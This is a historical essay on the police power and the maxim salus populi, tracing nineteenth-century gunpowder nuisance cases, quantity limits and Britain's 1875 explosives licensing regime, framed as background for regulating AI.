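# The police power and salus populi: how nineteenth-century law regulated dangerous trades and property, and what follows for AI

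## What the police power is and where the maxim came from

The police power is a government's general power to restrict persons and property for the sake of public health, safety, morals and welfare. In the United States it belongs chiefly to the states. Lemuel Shaw, chief justice of Massachusetts, used the term in this sense in *Commonwealth v. Alger*, an 1851 case about a wharf in Boston harbour. He wrote that every well-ordered government uses this power to make laws that keep gunpowder stores away from houses and highways, limit the height of wooden buildings in crowded districts, and stop owners from using their buildings for noxious trades or as hospitals for contagious diseases.

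Many of these laws applied before anyone was harmed, and owners who lost money usually received no compensation. Lawyers justified the laws with a Latin maxim, *salus populi suprema lex* ("the welfare, or safety, of the people is the supreme law"). Writers on artificial intelligence now cite this tradition because it restrained dangerous activities before any accident, in societies that took private property seriously. The dispute is over whether building a dangerous AI system is enough like storing gunpowder for the precedent to apply.

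### The maxim from Cicero to Locke

The maxim that American lawyers later quoted in support of fire codes began as a rule about military command. Cicero included it in a model code for Roman magistrates in *de Legibus*, around 51 BC. The code places the army wholly under the two chief magistrates, the consuls, "for the safety of the people is the supreme law", in Francis Barham's 1842 translation. A few lines earlier, the code allows citizens to appeal against a magistrate's penalties but allows no appeal from a general in the field. It assigns streets and aqueducts to other officials, the censors, and Cicero does not attach the maxim to their work.

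Translators disagree about what kind of rule the maxim was. WIST, an online collection of quotations, lists Barham's version with four later ones. Barham's "for" makes the people's safety the reason consuls should have so much power, so in his version the maxim enlarges their authority. James Zetzel's 1999 version, "For them let the safety of the people be the highest law", tells people who already hold power what their authority is for. Zetzel is closer to the grammar, because the Latin verb, *esto*, is an imperative.

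Seventeen centuries later Hobbes, in *Leviathan*, made the people's safety the sovereign's whole duty. His introduction compares the state to an artificial body whose "business" is *salus populi*. In chapter 30 he says that the law of nature obliges the sovereign to secure the people's safety and to answer for it only to God. He defined safety to include, beyond "a bare preservation", all the other contentments of life that people can earn by lawful industry without danger to the commonwealth. The sovereign was to provide for these through "a general providence", meaning public instruction and good laws, and to care for particular individuals only by protecting them from injuries when they complained. Nineteenth-century law likewise used both complaints about particular injuries and general rules laid down in advance.

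John Locke quoted the maxim in section 158 of the *Second Treatise* (1689) and called it a just and fundamental rule. He used it to defend an executive who reapportions seats in the legislature to match where people live. Locke supplied a respectable general statement of what government is for, which lawyers applied to other subjects, but he did not supply a theory of dangerous trades. According to Scheiber, in *State Police Power*, English writers of the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries often invoked the maxim to assert the full powers of Parliament, restricted only by the constitutional liberties that had accumulated over time.

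The maxim's scope depends on how one translates *salus*, which can mean health, safety, welfare or, in religious use, salvation. The word is translated as "safety" in all five scholarly translations that WIST collects, as "good" or "welfare" in the looser English versions in circulation, and as "welfare" in Scheiber's own rendering. A maxim about safety supports a limit on gunpowder or a quarantine but gives little support to a law against lotteries, while a maxim about welfare supports nearly anything that a legislature thinks will do people good. Rodriguez (2024), in *The Police Power in Our Republic's First Century*, describes the American police power as moving over the nineteenth century from righting specific wrongs to promoting the public good, and the historian William Novak puts the people's welfare at the centre of the period's regulation. Anyone who cites the tradition to support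 a new restriction has to say whether the restriction rests on safety or welfare.

### "Police" before police forces

In the eighteenth century, "police" meant the good order of a community and the rules that kept it. The word still had that sense in 1836, when an American encyclopedia applied it to the municipal rules, institutions and officers that maintained "order, cleanliness &c." (quoted in Cornell, 2021, *The Police Power and the Authority to Regulate Firearms in Early America*).

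Early American treatises copied their definition of public police from William Blackstone's *Commentaries on the Laws of England*, the standard account of English law. In a 1769 chapter, *Of Offences Against the Public Health, and the Public Police or Economy*, Blackstone defined public police as "the due regulation and domestic order of the kingdom". Under it individuals, "like members of a well-governed family", must conform to propriety, good neighbourhood and good manners, and be "decent, industrious, and inoffensive".

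The offences that follow are mixed. Blackstone puts plague and quarantine in a separate class, public health. Under police he lists secret marriages, bigamy, vagrancy, gaming, idleness, and breaches of a medieval statute, still unrepealed, that forbade serving anyone more than two courses at dinner except on great holidays. He also includes a statute against making, keeping or carrying too much gunpowder in one place or vehicle. It sits between fireworks, which could set fire to thatched and timber houses, and eavesdropping. Danger was one of several reasons for listing an offence, and bad manners was another. Blackstone gives no principle for separating the safety laws from the rest.

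Scheiber thinks the definition "serves badly as a guide" to what American governments did, and Rodriguez agrees. Rodriguez writes that the colonists wanted strong government that drew its authority from the people and had constitutional limits, not a king who would manage them as a father manages a household.

The third clause of the declaration of rights in Pennsylvania's first constitution, as printed in CSAC's *Pennsylvania Declaration of Rights, 1776* (2024), gives the people of the state a "sole, exclusive, and inherent right" to govern and regulate its "internal police". The fifth clause states that government exists for the common benefit, protection and security of the people, not for the advantage of any one man, family or set of men. Under the eighth, no part of a man's property can justly be taken for public uses without his own consent or "that of his legal representatives", and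 the people are bound only by laws they have assented to in the same way, for their common good. The clause protects the owner through a vote in the legislature and does not mention payment.

Cornell builds a large argument on the third clause. Americans of the founding period, he says, first thought of police as a right that the people exercised together through their legislatures, and he calls it the foundation of all their other liberties. In his account, judges gradually recast it, from Chief Justice John Marshall's Supreme Court onward, as a power of the state whose limits they would supervise. Cornell is writing against *District of Columbia v. Heller*, the Supreme Court's 2008 gun-rights decision, which gives him a reason to stress how much regulation the founders accepted. The wording of the text does support him, since Pennsylvania called regulation a right and listed it before the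 right to bear arms. The text is weaker evidence of how far the right reached. "Sole" and "exclusive" concern who may govern Pennsylvania, which was in dispute with London in 1776, and the clause lists no subjects and sets no limits.

### Two legal settings

The phrase "police power" does not appear in the United States Constitution. The Tenth Amendment reserves to the states, or to the people, whatever powers the Constitution does not give to the national government. Rodriguez (2024) points out in *Power for the People* that the amendment does not usefully define those powers. State constitutions did that, mainly by limiting a legislature that otherwise had general authority. Congress has no such general authority and must base each law on a power that the Constitution lists, such as the power over interstate commerce.

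For decades the Supreme Court described the states' power only as a remainder. Marshall spoke in 1824 of "that immense mass of legislation" which the states had not surrendered. His successor, Roger Taney, said in 1847 that the police power was nothing more or less than the powers of government inherent in every sovereignty. Scheiber objects that these formulas also covered taxation and the taking of land for public use, and gave a state judge no way to tell whether a regulation had gone too far. He credits Shaw with the first account a judge could use. Shaw reasoned that every owner, however complete his title, holds property on the implied condition that the legislature may regulate its use to prevent injury to other owners or to the rights of the community. Shaw said the restraints had to be reasonable and consistent with the constitution, but he admitted that it was much easier to recognise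 the power than to define its limits.

The Fourteenth Amendment added a second check in 1868. It forbids a state to deprive any person of life, liberty or property without due process of law, or to deny anyone the equal protection of the laws. Owners who had lost in the state legislature could now bring a federal constitutional claim, and so many did that the Supreme Court had to say more about what the police power was. The Court never settled on a definition, and in 1954 Justice William O. Douglas still called the attempt to trace the power's outer limits "fruitless".

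Britain did not need a doctrine of police power, because Parliament was sovereign and no court could set aside its Acts for interfering too much with property. Shaw thought it had never been doubted that Parliament had "full authority to regulate, protect, and secure all public rights". Blackstone cites many statutes on quarantine, gunpowder and fireworks without asking whether Parliament could pass them. Owners received compensation for a restriction only when Parliament chose to grant it.

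American judges sometimes compared a state's power to Parliament's. In *Thorpe v. Rutland Railroad* (1855), Chief Justice Isaac Redfield of Vermont held, in Scheiber's summary, that a state could regulate for general comfort, health and prosperity on the same basis as the British Parliament, except where a written constitution restrained it. Most American argument was about that exception. English law is therefore good evidence of how quantity limits, licences and quarantines worked in practice, but it can't reliably show what a constitution that protects property will allow.

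### One powder warehouse, three legal responses

Suppose a merchant keeps a large stock of gunpowder in a warehouse at the edge of a village. The merchant's basic duty comes from another Latin maxim, *sic utere tuo ut alienum non laedas* (*sic utere tuo* for short), which means "use your own property so as not to injure another's." It is narrower than *salus populi* because it concerns injury rather than general welfare, but it does not specify how far away the gunpowder must be kept or what the penalty is. The village needs one of three further bodies of law to settle those details.

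The oldest is prosecution for public nuisance, an act or condition that harms or endangers the public at large. Blackstone, who calls it common nuisance, explains that it leads to a criminal indictment because it would be unreasonable to give every inhabitant a separate lawsuit over an annoyance they all share. (A neighbour whose own land suffers has a civil claim for private nuisance.) In *61 Mass. 53*, Shaw writes that a powder magazine would be punishable in this way if it stood so near an inhabited village as to be "actually dangerous". The prosecutor has to prove that danger, usually after the merchant has built and filled the magazine. Shaw writes that everybody might agree that two hundred feet was too near and that two thousand feet was not. Between those distances, neither the merchant nor the villagers could know whether the magazine was lawful until a court had ruled.

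A statute can remove this doubt. The *1863 Vermont Gunpowder Storage Law* forbade anyone to keep more than fifty pounds of powder within fifty rods (825 feet) of another person's inhabited building, well inside the range of distances Shaw considered uncertain. Under such a rule, the prosecutor has to prove only the weight and the distance, not that the particular warehouse threatened anyone. This is police regulation, and Shaw accepted that it would catch some owners whose stores were safe. He said such laws may punish things that are not wrong in themselves, because those things tend to cause injury and, above all, because people need a definite rule they can understand and obey. He thought the rule also helped tradesmen, who had to know how near they could build before spending money.

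Third, the state could take the warehouse by eminent domain, the power to take private property for public use in return for compensation. If Massachusetts wanted the building for its own arsenal, it could make the merchant sell at a reasonable price.

Shaw would pay the merchant in that case but not when a statute empties the building, because the public occupies the building or profits from it only in the first case. An owner who may not store powder in town does lose money, since he has to pay to carry it from farther off, just as a landlord who may not let a house as a smallpox hospital loses rent. But the public has only stopped a harmful use, and on Shaw's view the owner never had a right to that use.

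The reasoning is strongest for gunpowder, where nobody doubts the harm. It weakens as the harm becomes less obvious, because a legislature that can call any use of property injurious never has to compensate owners for stopping it. Shaw thought the line between the two powers was "manifest in principle" but conceded that particular laws were often hard to place. His own case was hard to place because a ban on building wharves past a certain line in Boston harbour both prevents an obstruction and secures open water for other ships.

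## Gunpowder in towns: from nuisance trials to quantity limits

In 1806 New York's judges decided a real case like that of the village warehouse. The brothers Comfort and Joshua Sands kept fifty barrels of gunpowder, about 5,000 pounds at the usual hundred pounds to the barrel, in a Brooklyn building near houses and a public street. Nothing had exploded, but the state prosecuted the brothers for public nuisance and a jury convicted them. In the New York Supreme Court's *People v. Sands*, three of the four judges who gave opinions threw out the conviction. They disagreed with the fourth about how much danger is too much. More than forty years earlier, New York City, across the river, had answered that question with an ordinance that set a limit in pounds.

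### Two juries

Judge Brockholst Livingston presided at both trials of the Sands brothers and described them in his opinion. At the first, a Queens County jury heard that the powder magazine was strong, made of suitable materials and well protected. Livingston adds that it was brick and had lightning conductors. Nobody claimed that the owners ran it carelessly. Many neighbours were afraid of it, and Livingston thought their fear was sincere, but only one witness had ever heard of a magazine exploding, and only once. The jury acquitted the brothers.

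The second jury came from Kings County, which includes Brooklyn. By then the magistrates sitting with Livingston had ruled, as a matter of law, that a powder-house in such a place was a nuisance *per se* (in itself), however well it was built or run. Livingston disagreed but passed the ruling on to the jurors, who had only to find that the building was there. They convicted without hearing any testimony about how dangerous it was.

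The brothers then moved to arrest judgment, asking the court to set the verdict aside because the charge, even if true, described no offence. The motion confined the judges to the wording of the indictment, which mentioned the fifty barrels, the house, the neighbouring dwellings and the street, but not walls, locks or lightning rods. (According to Livingston, nobody tried to support a second count, which accused the brothers of carting powder through Brooklyn on iron-bound wheels.) The judges therefore had to decide whether keeping powder could be a crime solely because of its quantity and location, even if the owner took every care.

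### Possible and probable danger

The best English precedent was a short report of a trial before Sir John Holt, chief justice of the King's Bench from 1689 to 1710. The defendant had kept several barrels of powder in a house at Brentford, west of London, for a few days at a time until he could send them into the city. Holt ruled that a conviction required "apparent danger, or mischief already done". He added that powder was necessary for the defence of the kingdom, but was still a nuisance if kept where it endangered inhabitants or passers-by.

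Holt's test allows a court to act before an explosion if the danger is plain. It gives no measure of how likely the explosion must be, and no way to compare a likely small explosion with an unlikely large one. In *Sands*, Livingston called the rule too reasonable to resist and added a measure of likelihood. He wrote that an owner could keep powder anywhere, as long as it did not expose people nearby to "probable danger". A merely possible injury could not be enough, because even a hundredth of the brothers' stock might kill somebody, so a rule against every possible explosion would ban powder in all but very small amounts.

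Livingston also argued that a conviction would make Brooklyn less safe. He thought a shop that kept a reasonable quantity of powder for retail was more dangerous than a magazine holding much more, yet the shopkeeper would hardly be guilty of a nuisance. People entered a magazine only by day, and they took unusual care because an explosion would kill them first. Nobody brought fire near it, and lightning rods protected it. If the law forced magazines out to a deserted spot, the cost of transport and the risk of robbery would stop anyone from building them, and the powder would end up in ordinary houses.

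Livingston also worried about leaving the decision to local jurors, who, "however honest", would be open to imaginary fears that "artful men" would encourage. If Holt's rule did not protect the public well enough, he preferred that the legislature step in.

Ambrose Spencer, who dissented, also assumed that the Sands brothers had been careful, but he considered their care irrelevant. Disasters happen to prudent people, he wrote, and lightning might strike the house. In his view, only the location and quantity of the powder mattered, and a jury had already considered both. He asked whether anyone doubted that the law could stop a powder mill in the middle of a large town. The common law punished smells that merely made life uncomfortable, and even the common scold, a woman who habitually quarrelled with her neighbours, so Spencer could not see how it could fail to protect people's lives.

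Livingston answered the point about lightning by citing the conductors on the roof, which he knew about from the trial. Spencer refused to consider them because the indictment did not mention them. On the evidence the first jury heard, Livingston had the better estimate of how often a well-built magazine explodes, but Spencer paid more attention to what would happen to the neighbours if this one did. Neither tried to combine the chance of an explosion with the number of people it would kill.

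Chief Justice James Kent and Smith Thompson voted with Livingston on narrower grounds. Kent held that whether a powder-house near dwellings was a nuisance depended on the circumstances, which the prosecutor had to state so that the defendants could prepare and the court could judge. Fear without real danger was not enough. He also relied on an English Act of 1719, which made it unlawful to keep large stocks of gunpowder in London after a fixed date. If such stocks had already been nuisances, Kent reasoned, Londoners would not have put up with them and Parliament would not have needed to name a date. Spencer replied that statutes often add penalties for things the common law already forbids.

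Under Kent's reasoning, a better-drafted charge might succeed. In *Bradley v. People*, a later New York case, the indictment accused the owner of building and running a powder-house carelessly, and one judge could not see how the jury could have acquitted. But a charge of carelessness could not reach a careful owner with a very large stock, the case that troubled Spencer.

### Lightning strikes a magazine

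On 12 October 1847 lightning hit a Nashville powder-house that held 500 kegs. The explosion wrecked five houses about 150 yards away. The Nashville Historical Newsletter's *The Powder Magazine Explosion (1847)* cites a local newspaper that attributed three deaths to the explosion. The owner of the houses sued, and the case reached the Tennessee Supreme Court in 1851 as *Cheatham v. Shearon*.

Judge Green held that a magazine holding large quantities of powder in a populous part of a city was a nuisance *per se*. He conceded that the majority in *Sands* would have had a strong argument if powder could be set off only by people, because a secure enough building and careful enough keepers might then remove the danger. He considered lightning "decisive" because no care could prevent it. He answered Kent's remark about fear by saying that a fear of real danger is well founded, and that every thunderstorm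 would alarm the whole population if 500 kegs were stored in the heart of the city.

The judgment supports Spencer, but less firmly than it appears to. One explosion proves that lightning can destroy a magazine, which Livingston never denied, but not how often this happens. Green also wrote that lightning could strike "in defiance of every precaution" but did not discuss lightning rods, the precaution Livingston had relied on.

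New York moved part of the way towards Spencer's view in 1880. A fireworks maker had built a small brick magazine with double walls on a tidy site with hoses ready. It blew up in September 1877, for no apparent reason, and damaged a neighbour's property about 175 feet away. The trial judge told the jurors to find for the owner unless he had been careless, and they found for him. The New York Supreme Court approved this instruction in *Heeg v. Licht* (1878), reading *Sands* as a rule about negligence. The Court of Appeals, the state's highest court, reversed that decision two years later. It treated *Sands* as a ruling on the form of an indictment and held that, in a private suit for damages, liability depended on the magazine's location, the quantity it held and the other facts of the case, as well as on the owner's care.

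Elsewhere, courts still gave great weight to the care taken. As late as 1896, an Alabama court held in *Kinney v. Koopman & Gerdes* that a lawful occupation was not a nuisance in itself if precautions could make it safe. Ninety years after *Sands*, courts in Nashville, New York and Alabama could thus have reached different decisions about the same well-built magazine, and in most of these cases they ruled only after an explosion.

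Another weakness was that merchants could obey an order to remove powder by moving it somewhere at least as dangerous. In its *Heeg* opinion, the New York Supreme Court recounted how this happened at Syracuse. The village trustees told two merchants to remove about 600 pounds of powder from the loft of a store, and the merchants moved it to the upper floor of a wooden carpenter's shop, close to a lumber yard and several houses. The shop caught fire, and the explosion killed several people.

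### Limits in pounds

Parliament had begun to deal with these problems in 1719. Geoff Hooper, in *History of Explosives Legislation*, calls that year's Act the first serious measure comparable in scope to modern explosives law. It forbade anyone to keep more than 600 pounds of powder in London, Westminster or their suburbs, or within three miles of the Tower or of St James's Palace. (Kent gives the limit as six hundredweight, which would be 672 pounds at 112 pounds each.) According to the *History of Gunpowder Legislation in the United Kingdom*, the Act also let justices of the peace search for powder, limited cartloads to 2,000 pounds, required covered barrels, and let the justices compulsorily buy land outside London for new magazines. These magazines would give merchants somewhere to store the powder they had to move.

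Within six years, dealers were evading the limit by dividing their houses and warehouses into small compartments and treating each one as a separate place, which let them keep a large stock in each building. Parliament responded in 1725 by cutting the limit to 200 pounds and applying it to everything under one roof or in the adjoining yards. Any limit on quantity needs a similar rule about what counts as one store.

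The Act of 1772 covered the whole of Great Britain and extended the rules to manufacture. According to Hooper, it barred makers from working more than 40 pounds at a time under one pair of millstones, or drying more than 40 hundredweight. Its preamble first called for encouraging the trade, for the sake of defence and commerce, and then addressed the danger of explosions. The Act exempted mills on Crown land, so its rules did not bind the government's own factories.

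By 1762, New York City limited every house, shop and cellar within two miles of City Hall to 28 pounds of gunpowder (New York Common Council, *Laws, Statutes, Ordinances and Constitutions*, 1763). Anything more had to go to a public magazine on an island in the Fresh Water, a pond north of the town. The keeper charged three shillings a barrel for storage of up to a year and another shilling for turning the powder each month. He was liable to the owners for their powder, but not for losses from lightning, so merchants had to pay for the safer storage and still bear the lightning risk, over which the judges later disagreed.

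The legislature turned the ordinance into a detailed statute in 1788, printed in the New York Legislature's *Laws of the State of New York*:

- *Storage.* A person could keep 28 pounds in one place, divided among four stone jugs or tin canisters of at most seven pounds each. The rule ran to one mile north of City Hall.
- *Ships.* A captain arriving from sea had to land any powder within twenty-four hours, and before tying up at a wharf, and store it in a magazine.
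- *Carriage.* Powder in the streets had to travel in tight casks inside bags or leather cases.
- *Search.* The mayor, the recorder or any two aldermen could issue a warrant for a daytime search if an inhabitant swore to a reasonable suspicion.
- *Penalties.* An offender lost the powder and paid fifty pounds in money for every hundredweight of it. Anyone could sue for both.

During a fire, a fireman who found more than 28 pounds of gunpowder could seize it without a warrant and, after a hearing, keep it. This rule, like the right of anyone to sue, gave private people a financial reason to look for violations, which mattered because the city had no powder inspectors. Cornell counts the power to regulate, prohibit and inspect gunpowder among the most far-reaching uses of the police power in American history. The New York Act supports this view, though outside a fire it still required an oath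 and a magistrate's approval before anyone could search a building.

Good faith was no defence to breaking the limit. In the New York Supreme Court's *Foote v. Fire Department* (1843), a merchant argued that he had taken powder into his store only to pack it for shipment to Mobile, and that he had worked quickly and in good faith. Judge Cowen answered that the ban covered every act of possession, "whether for the immediate purpose of removal or not". The merchant's position was close to that of Holt's defendant at Brentford, except that Holt's defendant could argue about whether the danger was apparent. The statute replaced that question with a weight limit, which a shopkeeper could check with a pair of scales.

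Other American towns adopted similar rules. In *How to Stop Mass Shootings Without Violating the Second Amendment* (2026), D'Alessandro collects many of them to support modern limits on ammunition. The table compares some of his figures with those for London and New York.

| Place | Year | Most powder allowed in one place |
|---|---|---|
| London and Westminster | 1719 | 600 pounds |
| London and Westminster | 1725 | 200 pounds |
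| Philadelphia | 1787 | 30 pounds |
| New York City | 1788 | 28 pounds, in four containers |
| Boston | 1801 | 25 pounds |
| New Orleans | 1817 | 100 pounds |
| Providence | 1821 | 5 pounds |
| New Haven | 1827 | 1 pound, or 7 with a licence |

The limits in New Haven and New Orleans differed by a factor of a hundred, although a pound of powder was equally explosive in both cities. Some of the gap may reflect how closely the houses stood, and some may reflect how much trade each city wanted or how nervous its voters were. A fixed number made the law definite without ensuring that the number was right.

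The existence of these statutes also doesn't mean that people obeyed them. According to a Victorian official report reproduced in the *History of Gunpowder Legislation in the United Kingdom*, violations of the British Acts generally went unnoticed because no officer was specifically responsible for enforcing them, a weakness that helped lead to the Explosives Act 1875.

### Across the river

New York's limit, which made it illegal for a shopkeeper to keep 29 pounds of powder, did not apply in Brooklyn, a separate town across the East River. The Sands brothers kept about 180 times the city's limit there, and no statute applied to them. Livingston noted that the legislature had "not thought proper" to extend the Act to other districts and took this as evidence that such storage was lawful there. Spencer used the same Act as evidence of how much powder the legislature considered too much near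 houses.

The legislature knew about powder in Brooklyn. The Act printed just before the city's powder law in the 1788 volume created a fire company for Brooklyn and used the magazine of Comfort and Joshua Sands to mark the edge of the district. If this was the building in the later trials, it had stood for at least eighteen years by then, and some of the neighbours may have built their houses after it. The brothers' lawyers argued that the magazine came first, and one of Holt's rulings at Brentford favoured an owner in that position. Spencer would not consider the argument because nothing in the indictment supported it.

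A limit that stops at a boundary gives merchants a reason to store powder just beyond it, although nothing in the four opinions shows that the Sands brothers chose Brooklyn for that reason. Maine avoided this gap by giving every town the power to regulate powder. *The Revised Statutes of the State of Maine* (1840) let the selectmen, a town's elected officers, make rules for keeping and moving it. The rules took effect only after three weeks of publication in a newspaper or on notices in three public places. An offender paid between 20 and 100 dollars, half of it to whoever prosecuted, and the selectmen could seize the powder and, with a warrant, search for it.

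The Maine code also let anyone injured in an explosion of powder kept in breach of the town's rules sue whoever had custody of it, or the owner if the owner knew of the breach. The injured person had to prove the breach and the injury, but not negligence, the issue that occupied the New York courts in *Heeg*. This claim was unavailable in towns whose selectmen had made no rules, which left those towns in the same position as Brooklyn.

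State powder laws also had to fit with federal power over trade, since much of the powder arrived by sea. The Supreme Court touched on this in *Brown v. Maryland* (1827), which concerned a state law requiring importers to buy a licence. Chief Justice John Marshall struck the licence down as a tax on imports and an interference with foreign commerce. He added that the power to order the removal of gunpowder was part of the police power and remained with the states. In his view, an importer who paid to use a public magazine was paying for storage, not a duty. Cornell treats the passage as the classic statement of the police power over arms and ammunition. But Marshall was answering a hypothetical objection in a case that did not involve gunpowder, and he did not say how far a state could go.

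### One magazine or fifty shops

Livingston's claim that shops could be more dangerous than a magazine is easier to judge with some invented numbers. Suppose a town can keep its powder in one large magazine, which has a 1 in 1,000 chance of exploding in any year and would kill 100 people if it did. Or it can spread the powder over fifty shops, each of which has a 1 in 100 chance of exploding in any year and would kill 2 people if it did.

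Expected deaths per year are the annual chance of an explosion multiplied by the number of people it would kill. For the large store that is 0.001 × 100, or 0.1 deaths a year. For the shops it is 50 × 0.01 × 2, or 1.0 a year, ten times as many. Over thirty years, the town with the shops would have about fifteen explosions and thirty deaths on average, while the town with the store has a 97 per cent chance of no explosion. But an explosion at the store would kill 100 people at once, while one at a shop would kill at most 2.

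On these figures, Livingston is right that the store lowers expected deaths, but Spencer is right that the worst explosion would kill more people. The store keeps its advantage as long as it is less likely to explode than any one of the shops. Livingston's details about brick walls, daytime visits and lightning rods therefore matter, because his argument fails if the store's keepers are no more careful than a grocer.

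A quantity limit controls the worst explosion that any one building can cause, but not how many buildings hold powder or how carefully people handle it. If merchants met New York's limit by dividing the Sands brothers' 5,000 pounds into lots of 28 pounds, they would need 179 premises, and expected deaths could rise even though everyone obeyed the law. But where shops already hold large stocks, a limit makes each possible explosion smaller, and deaths fall. The compute thresholds in recent AI laws are also limits on size.

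New York also required surplus powder to go to the public magazine. This moved most of the stock away from houses instead of scattering it among them, so an explosion would kill fewer people. If the large store in the example stood where it could kill only 5 people, its expected deaths would fall from 0.1 to 0.005 a year. The closed jugs and leather covers reduced the chance that a spark would reach the powder.

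The example also assumes that the shops explode independently. In a street of wooden buildings, one fire could reach several shops and kill many more than two people in a day. New York's firemen had the power to seize powder during a fire without waiting for a magistrate, which dealt with this danger directly.

An explosion of about 600 pounds of gunpowder in a carpenter's shop at Syracuse killed several people, while the explosion of a far larger stock, the 500 kegs at Nashville, reportedly killed three. Two accidents can't establish a rule, but they fit Livingston's view that the kind of building matters as well as the amount of powder inside it. New York's Act of 1788 didn't limit how many shops could sell powder or who could run them. Providence began to control sellers in 1821, when it required a licence to sell gunpowder and made anyone who sold or stored it improperly liable for any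 resulting injuries.

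## Licensing and inspecting explosives works and steamboats

Britain's *Explosives Act 1875*, in force from 1 January 1876, required permission to build an explosives factory or a large magazine. Officials approved the site, the buildings and the amount of powder allowed in each building before work began, and inspectors could enter at any hour afterwards. The United States had inspected steamboats since 1838, but for decades it left supervision of the inspectors to local judges or officials. More than 1,700 people died in the loss of one boat during that period.

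### From Erith to the Regent's Canal

On the morning of 1 October 1864, two barges were loading gunpowder from a magazine on the marshes at Erith, on the Thames below London. One barge exploded, then the other, then the magazine. Hooper's *History of Explosives Legislation* reports that people felt the blast fifty miles away. Colonel Moody of the Royal Engineers inspected the other magazines nearby and found a public path two yards from their doors, one of which stood open with nobody in charge. A man walked past smoking a pipe, and boys regularly sold matches from door to door.

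Hooper thinks the worst defect of Britain's 1860 Gunpowder Act was that it was so hard to enforce. After Erith, the Home Secretary, Sir George Grey, sent Lieutenant Colonel Boxer of the Royal Artillery to examine mills and magazines around the country. Boxer reported in January 1865 that nobody could reasonably expect firms to do more than the ordinary voluntarily "when extra precautions entail extra cost". Because a careful maker would have had higher costs than a careless rival, Boxer's case for compulsion held even if every manufacturer wanted to be safe.

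Parliament took ten years to accept it. In 1871 a factory at Stowmarket that made guncotton, an explosive made by treating cotton with acid, blew up and killed 28 people. Another explosion killed 53 women at an ammunition factory in Birmingham. According to an account of the Birmingham inquest quoted in the Royal Institution's *Causes of accidental explosions in the 19th century*, open stoves stood in the middle of the powder sheds, and the women cooked their dinners on them and shook loose powder from their aprons into the fire. Vivian Majendie, an artillery officer who became the government's chief inspector of explosives, asked for permanent inspectors in 1871 and again in 1872, when he set out to show that manufacturers "habitually disregarded" the law.

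Officials had been preparing the Act for years when an explosion in London gave ministers a strong argument for passing it. Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, shows that the Commons appointed a select committee on explosives in April 1874 to consider public safety "with a due regard to the necessities of the trade". Richard Cross, the Home Secretary, based most of his Bill on its report. On 2 October 1874, six months after the committee was appointed, the barge *Tilbury* blew up on the Regent's Canal, carrying five tons of gunpowder and six barrels of petroleum. The explosion killed the crew, destroyed a bridge and damaged cages at the zoo. Hooper nevertheless treats this disaster as the cause of the Act. The National Archives' *Records of the Home Office, Explosives Inspectorate* similarly links the creation of the inspectorate to the explosion, which exposed how inadequate the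 old law was.

### How to get a licence

Suppose a manufacturer wanted to build a gunpowder mill in 1876. The procedure, in the Irish Statute Book's *Explosives Act, 1875*, began with the Home Secretary. The manufacturer sent him a draft of the licence it wanted, together with a scale plan. The draft had to give:

- the boundaries of the site and its distance from other buildings;
- the construction of each building and each protective mound;
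- the work to be done in each building;
- the most powder, and the most people, that each building could hold.

In effect, the applicant proposed the safety rules for its own works and the government corrected them. Two mills could therefore have different limits, which made sense because the safe quantity of powder depended on the walls around it and the distance to the next building. A single limit for a whole town, such as New York's 28 pounds, could not reflect either.

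The Home Secretary could reject the draft or approve it with changes. The manufacturer could ask the local authority to accept the site only after the Home Secretary had approved the draft. The manufacturer had to publish a notice at least a month before the hearing, and objectors had to send in their grounds seven clear days ahead. An objector whom the authority considered frivolous had to pay the applicant's costs of dealing with the objection. If the site lay within a mile of a town or harbour under another authority, that authority also received notice. New York City had no such right regarding the Sands brothers' magazine in Brooklyn.

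The local authority could refuse, agree, or agree on condition that the manufacturer took more precautions. A manufacturer who disliked the decision could appeal to the Home Secretary, who obtained the authority's reasons in writing and could overrule it. Building could then go ahead, but the licence took effect only when the Home Secretary was satisfied that the works were complete enough to use and matched the licence closely enough.

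Cross explained this order when he introduced the Bill, according to Hansard. Under the old law, local authorities at first decided alone, and he found them sometimes too lenient and sometimes too strict. They were "generally country gentlemen" who did their best but had "no real knowledge of the dangers". His Bill put the technical judgement first and gave it to people competent to make it. Local authorities still considered what stood near the site and what somebody might build there later, which they were better placed to judge.

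One member hoped that a refusal by the government's inspector would not be final, because that could hinder trade. But the Act allowed an appeal only against the local authority, not against the Home Secretary's rejection of a draft licence. It also barred the courts from hearing any objection to the legality of the Home Secretary's orders under it. Such a clause could not have protected an American statute from a constitutional challenge.

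The procedure was simpler for people who handled less powder. A mine or quarry could keep up to two tons in a store licensed by the local authority, which had to grant the licence if the building and its site met national rules. A shopkeeper only had to register, for a fee of no more than a shilling a year. People who kept up to 30 pounds for their own use did not have to register. Cross said that with the register "it would always be known where powder was", which no earlier British law had achieved.

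A licence did not protect its holder from lawsuits by neighbours. The Act preserved every existing lawsuit or indictment for nuisance, so the owner of a licensed mill could still have to argue in court about danger, as the Sands brothers had.

### Working under the licence

Once the mill opened, the manufacturer had to keep to the terms of its licence. If it stored more powder than the licence allowed, or put up a new building without permission, it could forfeit the powder and be fined up to £50 for a first offence, plus £50 for each day the breach continued. Magistrates, who heard the ordinary cases, could impose no more than £100, so a larger fine, such as the £550 possible for a ten-day breach, required a full trial.

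The Act added rules for every gunpowder factory, most of them meant to prevent sparks. No iron or steel could be exposed where it might touch the powder. Workers had to wear suitable shoes and clothes without pockets, and the occupier could search them for matches. Magazines had to have lightning conductors unless the Home Secretary thought them unnecessary. A notice in each dangerous building gave the quantity it could hold, so any worker could see whether the manager was exceeding the limit. The fine for breaking one of these rules was up to £10, and a repeat offender could be fined a further £10 a day.

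Each manufacturer also had to write special rules for his factory's staff, subject to the Home Secretary's approval. If the Home Secretary demanded a change that the manufacturer thought unreasonable, the dispute went to arbitration. An owner could escape punishment for a worker's offence by proving that he had issued proper orders, enforced them with due diligence and done all he could to prosecute the worker. The New York merchant who had only been packing powder for Mobile had no such defence.

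In committee, Captain Nolan objected that a penalty of £50 a day would "suppress all small manufacturers". According to Hansard, Cross replied that the Bill set penalties below the old level and that manufacturers had approved it. Their approval is weaker evidence than he suggested, because large firms would benefit from rules that small competitors could not afford to follow. Manufacturers may instead have approved for the reason Boxer had given ten years earlier, that careful firms would benefit from rules that bound their careless competitors. Nobody in the exchange offered figures that would show which explanation was right.

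Existing factories had much easier terms. Their owners had three months from the start of 1876 to apply for a "continuing certificate", which the Home Secretary had to grant. If no earlier law or licence limited how much gunpowder a magazine could hold, the certificate set the limit at the building's capacity on 1 January 1875. Cross told the Commons that the owners would be "in exactly the same position as at present", and that he wanted the applications so that he would know where the factories were. The Act therefore protected the public much less from badly sited works that already existed than from new ones.

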